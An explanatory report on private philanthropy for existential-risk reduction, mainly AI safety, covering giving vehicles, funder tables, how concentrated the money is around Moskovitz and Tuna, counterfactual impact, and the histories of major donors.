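# Giving by wealthy individuals to reduce existential risk: who gives, how projects are chosen, and whether the money fills gaps

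## Existential-risk causes, wealthy donors and the routes their money takes

Existential-risk philanthropy is private giving meant to lower the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. It is a small part of philanthropy, and a few very rich people supply most of its money. The largest givers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

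### The risks and the causes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. "Global catastrophic risk" is a wider term that covers any risk of worldwide disaster, including disasters that civilisation would survive. A pandemic that killed one person in twenty would be a global catastrophe but almost certainly not an existential one.

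The difference matters when reading budgets, because funders often use the wider label. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds work on AI risk, lists Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety giving for 2026 as $1 billion in its summary table, but its longer entry describes the same $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks. If any of that money goes to pandemics, the table overstates AI safety giving.

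The usual existential-risk causes are advanced AI, engineered pandemics (outbreaks of germs that somebody has altered or built), nuclear war and asteroid impact. For AI, donors fund "AI safety", which is technical, policy and training work meant to prevent catastrophic harm. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) gives an example of the dangers that concern Coefficient Giving, an autonomous system that designs a deadly new pathogen. That example overlaps with engineered pandemics. Nuclear war is the oldest man-made risk of the four. Private donors play a minor part in work on asteroid impact, the only natural risk, because public space agencies pay for most of the search for dangerous objects.

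### Who counts as a wealthy donor

Outside this field, people usually classify donors by wealth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tracking a Quarter Century of Giving*, for example, counts Americans worth $30 million or more as "ultra-high-net-worth". Funders of existential-risk work care more about how much a person gives each year, and they publish thresholds for annual giving.

Longview Philanthropy, which has advised major donors since 2018, has the lowest of the main giving thresholds. It offers its AI grant recommendations and access to a private fund to people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI work and already understand the case for it, whom it calls high-net-worth donors. Its full advisory service is for people who give more than $1 million a year and may increase their giving substantially. That service includes tailored teaching, introductions to experts, checks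 on grantees and assessments of impact. Coefficient Giving invites anyone giving over $250,000 a year in AI safety to ask about matching opportunities.

Advisers use these thresholds more to ration staff time than to define who counts as a wealthy donor. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that its advice to donors had no firm minimum. Measuring donors by wealth and by annual giving can also give different results. Someone worth $30 million who donates 1% of it a year gives $300,000, which is enough for Longview's recommendations and Coefficient Giving's threshold but well short of the minimum for Longview's full service.

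### Five legal vehicles

A donor has to choose a vehicle to hold the money before it reaches a project. The rules below are those of US federal law, but several funders work under other countries' rules. Macroscopic, for example, is Swiss, and the Astralis Foundation is British with a Swedish sister organization. Many donors also combine vehicles. Arnold Ventures, the giving operation of Laura and John Arnold, contains a foundation, a separate initiative and a donor-advised fund, according to Inside Philanthropy's *What Exactly Is a Philanthropic LLC?*

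A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company and spends it mostly on grants. Brown, McGerty and Teodosio (2026) explain in *Understanding the 5% Payout Rule* that Congress imposed a minimum payout because the money comes from so few people. To calculate the payout, the IRS, the federal tax agency, starts from 5% of the market value of the foundation's assets, excluding those used for its charitable work and subtracting any debt taken on to buy the rest. A foundation with $100 million in shares and no debt therefore has to distribute roughly $5 million a year.

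In an example from the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*, a family foundation that ends its tax year $50,000 short of the required payout has until the end of the next tax year to make up the difference. Under the rules in the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that remains $1 million short after its deadline owes 30% of the shortfall, or $300,000, for each year or part of a year until it pays. It owes a further tax of 100% if it still has not paid within 90 days of a notice from the agency. A foundation may, however, set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects.

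Foundations are also the most open of the five vehicles. Their annual returns list the grants they make, and their contributors' identities are public too, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. A board of directors or trustees makes the decisions and owes its legal duties to the foundation, not the donor. The donor can sit on that board, however, and so gives up some control but not all of it.

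The Stanford Social Innovation Review described in 2018 two other limits that affect technology fortunes in particular. A private foundation may not lobby, and it generally may not hold more than about 20% of a company's voting stock after a grace period of five years, which can be extended to ten.

Donors can avoid all of this by giving through a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary company that they own. An LLC has no minimum payout, it can lobby and invest as it likes, and its owners decide everything, including whether to close it and take the money back. HistPhil (2023), a site on the history of philanthropy, stresses that the public learns only what the company chooses to share. However, donors generally get no charitable deduction until the company gives to a nonprofit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using For-Profits to Funnel Big Sums to Charities Raises Transparency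 Concerns*.

Although Coefficient Giving is an LLC with several affiliated nonprofits, it publishes a database of its grants. Outsiders rely heavily on this database, but it is incomplete. Manifund found that it omits a $160 million grant that Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026 to an organisation called Resolution.

A donor-advised fund resembles a charitable bank account. Federal law, quoted in the Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds*, requires that the account be separately identified by its donor's contributions, that a sponsoring charity own and control it, and that the donor have, or reasonably expect, the privilege of advising on it. The sponsor therefore has the final say in law, but in practice it typically pays out quickly when the donor advises it to, according to Oxford University Press (2017).

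A donor who gives to a donor-advised fund takes the tax deduction immediately, but no law sets a deadline for the money to leave the fund. Donors can deduct the full market value of unlisted shares that have appreciated if they give them to a donor-advised fund, but only the original purchase price if they give them to a private foundation. No public filing has to link a grant to a particular donor.

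People disagree about whether money gets stuck in these accounts. Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022) gives an average payout of 23.8% of the previous year's assets, compared with about 8% for private foundations. It also reports a 2020 study in which James Andreoni and Ray Madoff contended that this rate overstates how much reaches charities. The average can also hide a single large account that pays nothing for years while thousands of others pay promptly.

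A pooled fund takes money from several donors and lets its managers choose the grants. Unlike in a donor-advised fund, no donor has a separate account to direct. "Pooled fund" is not a category in tax law, so the rules depend on the host. A US public charity has no minimum payout, as Brown and colleagues note, and IRS rules generally don't require it to publish its contributors' names. Astralis runs one such fund, Shared Horizons, with money from more than a dozen donors, but its website gives no totals.

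The simplest route is a direct gift, in which the donor pays the charity doing the work from a personal account. The donor chooses the recipient, has no minimum payout to meet and makes no public filing about the gift. Unless the charity is a private foundation, it can keep the donor's name private. Some charities disclose gifts anyway. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page. Donors who use Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* can also give directly by paying the recommended groups themselves, or they can let Coefficient Giving handle the contracts and transfers.

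All this makes private giving hard to count. A donor who puts $50 million into a donor-advised fund one year and recommends that it go to a research institute the next has given $50 million once, though it shows up twice. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's annual ranking of American donors avoids this double counting by leaving out what donor-advised funds and family foundations pay out, but it can't count contributions to them that donors don't disclose. ThinkAdvisor's *12 Biggest US Mega Donors to Charity in 2025* (2026) reports that MacKenzie Scott, whose grants came to some $7 billion that year, is missing from the ranking because she declined to give details of such contributions.

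### Pledge, commitment and disbursement

A pledge is a statement of intent to give, a commitment is a grant the funder has approved, and a disbursement is money the funder has paid. The three amounts can differ greatly for the same donor, and headlines tend to report the largest.

The best-documented case lies outside existential risk. In December 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth more than $45 billion. About a year later their LLC, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, announced a $3 billion grant for medical research over ten years, roughly 7% of the pledge. It began with $600 million, a little over 1% of the pledge, to create a research institute called Biohub. Donors often pay launch gifts of that size in instalments, so $600 million is best treated as the most that could have been paid by then. This doesn't mean that the couple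 broke their word, but somebody planning a laboratory's budget in 2016 could not have used the $45 billion figure.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, planned in mid-2026 to invest more than $1 billion over the following year across several programmes, including disease research. By late September, it had announced $815 million, approved grant agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Manifund's summary of an Inside Philanthropy report. These four figures describe the same stream of money at different stages, so adding them would count some of it more than once. The foundation measures its $1 billion goal by approved agreements, so it could meet the goal before paying out most of the money.

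Funders can also withdraw a grant after recommending it. In September 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, published its recommended grants for the year. Three days later it withdrew a recommended grant to one individual because of his public statements. He had already received a grant under the fund's fast-track scheme, and the funders will not pay the rest of the recommended amount.

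### Room for more funding and counterfactual impact

Even money that has arrived may change little. Two ideas help to estimate its effect. An organisation's room for more funding is the amount it could use effectively on top of what it already expects to receive. The counterfactual impact of a grant is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it.

Suppose a research group can use $1 million well next year, and a large foundation will provide all of it unless someone else does. The group then has no room for more funding. If a donor gives it $1 million anyway, the group does the same research it would have done, and the foundation keeps the $1 million it would have given. The donor's impact is therefore whatever the foundation does with that money. If the foundation spends it on its next-best project, which does 60% as much good per dollar, the gift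 achieves as much as $600,000 of the group's work. If the foundation has no other project and leaves the money invested, the gift has achieved nothing yet.

Donors rarely know for certain what another funder would have done. Write *p* for the chance that the other funder would have paid, and *r* for the value of its next-best project relative to this one. The expected impact of the gift is then

$1 million × [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *r*].

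With *p* at 70% and *r* at 60%, that comes to $720,000. Donors usually argue about *p*, but *r* matters about as much and is harder to see from outside.

A gift from another donor can also increase what Good Ventures gives to the same group. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, which has an interest in attracting other donors, estimates that when a group is at that limit, each dollar from another funder lets Good Ventures give about one more. A $1 million gift would then bring the group about $2 million, but Good Ventures would otherwise have spent the second million on something else. If that alternative was 60% as good, the match adds $400,000 of value and the whole gift is worth $1.4 million. The effect disappears for groups that haven't reached the limit.

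METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, appears to have room for more funding. It takes no money from AI laboratories, and it was not a Coefficient Giving grantee when Coefficient Giving staff suggested it to individual donors. Its founder, Beth Barnes, called hiring its central constraint, and it needs money to offer competitive salaries. This is decent evidence that a gift to METR would not simply replace money from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, but it doesn't show what other donors would have done.

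Room for more funding also shrinks as money comes in. Coefficient Giving gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and conceded that further money sent through GiveWell would do less good per dollar than in the past couple of years. The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* concluded that people giving millions should probably build new capacity instead of adding to the same pool of money.

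Three questions matter more than the size of a gift. Who gives this money, and why to these causes? What slows it down between the donor's account and a working project? Does it fill gaps that governments and large foundations leave, or pay for things that somebody would have funded anyway?

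## How much is given, by whom and for which risks

The fullest current count covers AI safety, the cause that receives most of the money. Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 lists thirteen funders, including Manifund itself, which runs a grant platform. The figures add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. The 2026 total mixes approved grants with plans, extrapolations and guesses, so the last column of the table below gives the basis for each entry.

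### The funders of AI safety

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 | Grants it expects to commit |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 | Estimate from grants in preparation |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 | Upper limit for all its causes |
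| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 | Target for money "mobilized" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 | Expected payments from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 | Expected grants from its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about $15M | $40M | 1 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | 1 | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
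| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | 2 | One year's share of a €50M commitment |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 | Ten months of donations, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 | Mostly money left in the fund it replaced |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1.85B** | **140** | |

Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, runs funding rounds in which part-time evaluators advise a group of donors. JueYan Zhang, formerly of the investment firm BlackRock, runs AISTOF, which pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps. Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences, which focuses on academic research. BlueDot Impact trains people for AI safety work and began making grants on a large scale only in 2026. The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR fund in September 2026 and will spread its money over three to seven years. The Transformative AI Fund replaced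 the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August.

### How firm the figures are

Manifund builds the table from public grant lists, job adverts, funders' posts and some private messages. For funders that work on several causes, Manifund tries to count only the money and staff for AI safety. For example, 43 of the 119 people who work on grants at Coefficient Giving are on AI teams, and Manifund adds a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff to reach 75. Manifund calls its numbers "often best guesses", and some are much better than others.

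Manifund warns of double counting but expects it to matter little. Some of Coefficient Giving's money also appears in BlueDot's row, some of AISTOF's in Manifund's, and some of the old Long-Term Future Fund's in Lightcone's. These known overlaps would come to about $17 million, or 1% of the total, even if every dollar that BlueDot grants in 2026 came from Coefficient Giving. Gifts from donors whom Longview advises may also overlap with other rows, but no public record would show it.

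The expectations for 2026 are a bigger problem. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its causes, including animal welfare. Astralis had mobilised more than $60 million by August and hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year, but its goal of granting $100 million is for 2027. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November.

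Longview's figure of $200 million for 2026 could instead be too low. Its published lifetime total for AI rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If that rise reflects new giving, and the second half of the year matches the first, Longview will direct about $354 million in 2026.

The figures in seven rows (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences and GTR) are based on plans or estimates of this kind. They total $720 million, or 85% of the money expected from funders other than Coefficient Giving.

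The table also omits some money. The Future of Life Institute, an older nonprofit concerned with AI risk, lists eight grants worth $7.08 million for 2025. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records the foundation's grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings of leading scientists on AI risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects, from a fund that the AI companies' joint body manages. Adding all three to the 2025 total would raise it by only about 2%.

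Unpublished gifts could matter more, but they are hard to count. In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a database of available grant records. According to *Announcing Trace*, it began with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants, and by November it held $3.5 billion. Manifund (2026) cautions on the database's page that AI assigns most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders who report nothing are guesses. Trace lists $25 million for AISTOF in 2026, while the funder table lists an expected $40 million. The lower figure may cover only part of the year, but neither is easy to check because Trace itemises just 9% of its estimate of AISTOF's giving since 2023.

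### How concentrated the money is

In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the table's $566 million, or 72%. In 2026 it is expected to supply $1 billion of $1.85 billion, or 54%. Much of the drop in its share is due to money from the OpenAI Foundation, which is not an individual's. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share is $1 billion of $1.6 billion, or 62%.

These percentages are imprecise. If the amounts in all seven uncertain rows were half what is expected, Coefficient Giving's share of the full 2026 table would be 67% instead of 54%. If Longview reached $354 million and everyone else met expectations, Coefficient Giving's share would be 50%. Its 2025 share is more certain but probably a little high, because the table has no 2025 entry for Astralis, which says it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $30 million of that was deployed in 2025,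 the share would drop to 69%.

Counting by organisation also hides how much each donor gives. In 2026, Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Manifund reports that Moskovitz is funding $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended, and Tallinn the other $34.10 million. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding both sums to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion raises his apparent share from 54% to 56% of the table's total, or from 62% to about 65% without the OpenAI Foundation. The Lightcone figure dates from when its organisers expected a round of $15–25 million. The round has since grown to about $45 million, and he may have given more.

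But this wrongly treats all of Coefficient Giving's money as Moskovitz and Tuna's. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and that over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures. He doesn't say how much of the $200 million went to AI. If outside donors supply a fifth of the AI money in 2026, the couple's part of the $1 billion is $800 million. Adding the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone brings this to $834 million, which is 45% of the table's total, or 52% if the OpenAI Foundation is excluded.

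One couple probably supplies about half of the money in the table, though estimates from 45% to 65% are defensible. Tallinn is the next largest donor who can be identified. He offered Lightcone's first round $10 million on condition that others matched it, which would bring his 2026 total in these two vehicles to about $44 million, roughly a twentieth of the couple's. Larger donors than Tallinn may be giving through Longview or Macroscopic, but the table doesn't show whose money those two move.

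BlueDot gives far less money than Coefficient Giving but makes many more grants. It made about 1,250 in the first ten months of 2026, averaging around $7,300. Coefficient Giving's public lists showed 88 for the year by mid-October, averaging about $3.3 million. A student who wants a few thousand dollars for a project is therefore much more likely to deal with BlueDot than with Coefficient Giving. But some of BlueDot's money comes from Coefficient Giving, which made it a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025.

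### Coefficient Giving's competing totals

When one funder supplies most of the money, the field's total depends heavily on how that funder's grants are counted. At least five counts are in circulation.

| What the count covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own figure, technical AI safety only | $46M | $157M | no figure |
| Its own figure, technical safety, security and field-building | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected |
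| Public list of its AI fund | no figure | $324M | $241M by mid-October |
| Public lists of its AI fund and its general catastrophic-risk fund | no figure | $409M | $287M by mid-October |
| Outside estimate from public grants | $63.6M | no figure | no figure |

The second row comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). All its figures are commitments. "Field-building" means recruiting, training and connecting people who might work on the problem. The post reports biosecurity separately, so the expected $1 billion appears to be for AI alone.

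Manifund's $409 million for 2025 is higher than Coefficient Giving's own $351 million because it combines two public lists, one of $324.3 million for the Navigating Transformative AI fund and one of $85.0 million for a fund that supports work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity programmes. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes this work as including general academic research and projects that strengthen effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, so some of the $85.0 million is not AI safety money.

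On the other hand, the AI fund's list by itself falls short of the $351 million, so some grants must be missing or listed elsewhere. According to Berger's letter, the technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, while the public list for the whole AI fund has 189. Using $351 million instead of $409 million changes little, lowering the field's total for 2025 to $508 million and Coefficient Giving's share to 69%.

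The lists also change after publication. Over two weeks in September 2026, the general fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving re-dated or reclassified some entries.

For 2026 the gap is much wider. By mid-October the two lists showed $287 million for the year, less than the $352 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed in August alone. The lists omit the $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these brings the total to about $527 million. The remaining $470 million or so was either unpublished or not yet committed, and outsiders can't tell how much was in each category.

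A published commitment can cover several years of spending. The Redwood grant covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI covers three. Spread evenly, the two grants come to about $58 million a year, but the full $138 million is counted when it is committed. Grantees' spending will therefore rise more slowly than the jump from $351 million to $1 billion suggests.

That jump surprised even the people who made it. In a March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money later. By September, the organisation was on course to nearly triple its 2025 figure. Because this forecast changed so much within a year, the other funders' forecasts in the table also warrant caution.

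Outside estimates for earlier years were much lower. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post updated in January 2025, put the field's total for 2024 at $111.2 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. The post counted only research on risks from advanced AI and relied on public grant data. The $63.6 million figure falls between the $46 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical work that year and the $168 million it reports for the wider portfolio.

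Measures of concentration depend heavily on the definition used. On the post's figures, Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of the money in 2024. If we replace its $63.6 million with $168 million and leave the other funders unchanged, the field's total rises to about $216 million and Open Philanthropy's share to 78%. The difference between the post's 57% for 2024 and Manifund's 72% for 2025 could therefore come entirely from definitions, rather than from the field becoming more concentrated.

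The growth is too large for differences in definition to explain. The same post estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2017. Coefficient Giving committed more than that in August 2026, though it used a broader definition.

### AI, pandemics and nuclear war

AI receives the largest share wherever a funder breaks down its giving by risk. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024 and $65 million in 2025, and between five and six times as much to AI in each year. Its biosecurity giving is growing quickly, however, and reached more than $150 million in 2026 by early September. A copy of the biosecurity fund's page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 gives its lifetime giving as more than $260 million, so the 2026 commitments equal more than half of that sum.

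The Survival and Flourishing Fund leans even further towards AI. It recommended about $34 million in 2025. Many recipients do more than one kind of work, so the amounts for each cause are given as ranges. AI received between $28.2 million, counting only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI, and $30.6 million, counting every organisation that does some AI work. The midpoint is about 86% of the round. Biosecurity received between $2.3 million and $2.9 million, or about 7.5%. All other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, together received between $30,000 and $292,000, or less than 1%. The rest went to other causes, such as longevity, fertility and forecasting.

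These classifications are rough and based on what the organisations publish about themselves, but AI's lead is far too big for a few mistakes to overturn. By the same classifications, the fund's $35 million in the table for 2025 overstates its AI giving by about $5 million.

Data on giving is scarcest for nuclear war. Longview Philanthropy co-launched a $10 million Nuclear Consortium in 2025 to help revive private funding for nuclear risk, which had fallen. The $10 million is for a single initiative and may cover several years, so it isn't a yearly total for nuclear philanthropy. Even if all of it arrived in one year, it would be less than 3% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025. Longview went into 2026 with four nuclear grantmakers and six for AI, an unusually even split for a funder in this field.

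Coefficient Giving is so large that its choices largely determine how the whole field's money is divided between risks. Less than half of its own funding in 2025 went to catastrophic risks. AI and biosecurity together received $416 million, at most 42% of the more than $1 billion it directed. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that global health has received the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving so far.

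The two causes may receive about the same amount in 2026. EA Funds (2026), which runs the Transformative AI Fund, notes that the $1 billion for GiveWell is up from a planned $175 million. Coefficient Giving described that increase as a one-off surge, but it aims to keep increasing its AI funding as long as it finds work worth backing.

The couple can afford to continue. In late 2025, Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion, plus money in donor-advised funds. If the couple gave $1 billion a year for AI and nothing for other causes, the $21 billion would last 21 years without investment growth.

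### Small gifts and company spending

Small donors barely affect these totals. Longview Philanthropy reports that its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. The average gift was about $690, though a few larger gifts may have supplied much of the money. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments that year were 234 times the fund's total, and in August 2026 it was committing $1.5 million about every three hours.

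Small donors do give in other ways. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that members of Giving What We Can, who promise at least 10% of their lifetime income to charity, give about $1 million a year to AI safety. But Longview is closing one of the public funds open to small donors, the Emerging Challenges Fund. Another, the Long-Term Future Fund, got about half its money from direct donations in 2022 and has since closed. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is raising money from the public.

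All of this giving is small compared with what companies spend on building AI. Tuna told Forbes India that "hundreds of billions of dollars" were going into making AI more capable, which reasonably means at least $200 billion. The $566 million given to AI safety in 2025 was less than 0.3% of that, and the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would be less than 1%. Tuna funds safety work and so has a reason to stress the gap, but no plausible correction to the funder table would close it. Donors can't use the ratio to work out how much money safety work needs, however, because much of the spending on capability goes to chips and data centres.

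AI companies also pay for their own safety research, which the funder table leaves out. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated this spending at $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller firm Conjecture. It multiplied the number of safety staff by an average wage, then doubled the result to cover other costs. The estimate is old for such a fast-growing industry. The post also called it conservative at the time, because the doubling rule came from the accounts of nonprofits, which probably spend far less on computing than companies do.

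## Why individual donors choose these causes, and what they decline to fund

When one couple supplies about half of a field's money, their interests and dislikes affect what everyone else in it can do. The table lists seven donors whose histories are public enough to compare, counting each married couple as one. The amounts include gifts, grants and promises, so they can't be added up.

| Donor | Source of wealth | Main vehicle | Documented amount |
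| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook | Good Ventures, advised by Coefficient Giving | About $330M in AI-risk grants by 2023 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, later investments | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.1M of the fund's 2026 main round |
| Elon Musk | PayPal, Tesla, SpaceX | Gift to the Future of Life Institute | $10M in 2015 |
| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum | Gift of tokens to the same institute | About $665M at its value in 2021 |
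| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Google | Schmidt Sciences | $10M for AI safety in 2025 |
| Jed McCaleb | Cryptocurrency | Navigation Fund | $20M a year, announced in 2023 |
| Jan Beckers | Technology investing | Global Technology Risk (GTR) Foundation | €50M committed in September 2026 |

### How the donors came to the cause

Moskovitz and Tuna started with a general interest in giving well, and their advisers led them to AI. They set up Good Ventures in 2011 and partnered with GiveWell, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy. According to Campos and Schiff's book chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Karnofsky developed Open Philanthropy's AI risk programme from 2016.

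Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's letter for 2025 that he at first doubted the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues at Open Philanthropy thought. Karnofsky and a few others therefore probably influenced the choice of causes more than any consensus among the staff did. If the couple had teamed up with different advisers in 2011, much of this money could easily have gone elsewhere.

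The couple also want to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending this requires. A year later he described the foundation as eager to speed up.

Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, discovered AI risk through his own reading. Around the time he was leaving Skype, he read essays on the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and arranged to meet him. By about 2010 he was speaking at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, judged that Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger than any other technology investor, though Musk was much better known for worrying about it.

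Tallinn is unusually open about his giving. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* sets out his policies and a concrete commitment for 2020 to 2024, and he later published an overview for each of those years. He also leaves much of the judgement to others. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of the twelve people who evaluated grants for him that year, and the other three chose to stay anonymous.

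Tallinn also invests in AI companies and spends the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that critics of this policy have a fair point, but replies that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money without him, and that he has more to give when his investments do well. He adds that his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when those investments should pay off.

In 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute, whose founders included Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the institute used the money for research grants. By the end of the year he was helping to found OpenAI. Campos and Schiff write that Musk and other donors gave OpenAI $1 billion, but that was the amount they jointly pledged. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk still gave OpenAI,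 which set out to build advanced AI, several times the $10 million he gave the institute in 2015.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made what is probably the largest single gift in the field. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him a huge share of its tokens, unasked, as a publicity stunt. In May 2021 he gave many of them away, including some to the Future of Life Institute, which valued what it received at about $665 million. That figure may overstate what the gift was worth in cash, because selling a large holding of such a token can push its price down.

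The gift gave a small charity a fortune of its own, and the institute named a PhD fellowship in AI safety after Buterin. By late 2026 it had paused the fellowship to reassess it, according to Manifund. The institute's only open programme pays people to make online content about AI risk. The institute lists $7.08 million in grants for 2025, about 1% of the tokens' original value, though it also spends money on its own staff and campaigns.

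Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade, and his wife, Wendy, came to AI safety as funders of science. Most of their AI funding through Schmidt Sciences still goes to beneficial uses of AI and to making AI more capable. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced 27 projects under a $10 million AI safety programme, an average of about $370,000 each.

Jan Beckers, who founded the investment firm BIT Capital, gave smaller amounts for three years before committing the €50 million. He and his sister Lisa set up the GTR Foundation in Berlin in 2023, and she runs it. Its early grantees included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and an initiative that supports whistleblowers in AI companies. The foundation prefers to fund people rather than predefined projects.

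### What the cases have in common

All seven fortunes come from technology or investing in it. The simplest explanation for the donors' choice of causes is that they already knew people who worried about AI, or read the same things. Campos and Schiff trace the field's culture to three overlapping groups. Transhumanists hoped technology would take humanity beyond its present limits. Rationalists gathered around Yudkowsky's writing and tried to reason better. Effective altruists brought an interest in measuring what charity achieves, and later most of the money.

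These groups were strong in Silicon Valley, so a founder there could come across their ideas socially. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was MIRI's main donor when Yudkowsky introduced him to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Thiel became the first investor in their company, DeepMind, which set out to build AI that could match people at any task. The same circle of friends helped produce both the charities that warned about advanced AI and a company that builds it.

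Campos and Schiff argue that such ties may discourage the field from funding work that AI companies would find too hostile. They compare these ties to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. The worry is reasonable, but they don't identify any grant that a funder turned down for this reason. Their chapter draws mainly on published work and journalism, and they call for interviews and historical research to test its account. Campos also has a stake in the field, having founded an AI safety nonprofit.

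Their better-supported point is that donors can't measure whether they have helped prevent extinction in the way they could test a river's water after paying to clean it up. The disaster either hasn't happened yet or leaves nobody to learn from it. Donors in this field therefore rely heavily on people whose judgement they trust, which helps to explain why some of them stay with one adviser for so long. Moskovitz and Tuna have worked with the same organisation and its forerunners since the early 2010s, and Tallinn has used the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. Not every donor follows this pattern. Buterin made a single enormous gift, and Beckers built a foundation with his sister.

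Seven cases can't show how likely a rich person is to support this work, because all seven are on the list for giving money or saying they would. Seven donors would be a high success rate if 20 people of similar wealth had heard the same arguments, but a low one if 2,000 had. Nobody has counted the people who heard the arguments and gave nothing.

Donors who give publicly may also differ from those who give anonymously. When Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, its tentative list of funders included two anonymous donors who planned to give at least $5 million between them. Donors like these may have inherited their money or made it in industries that the table doesn't cover.

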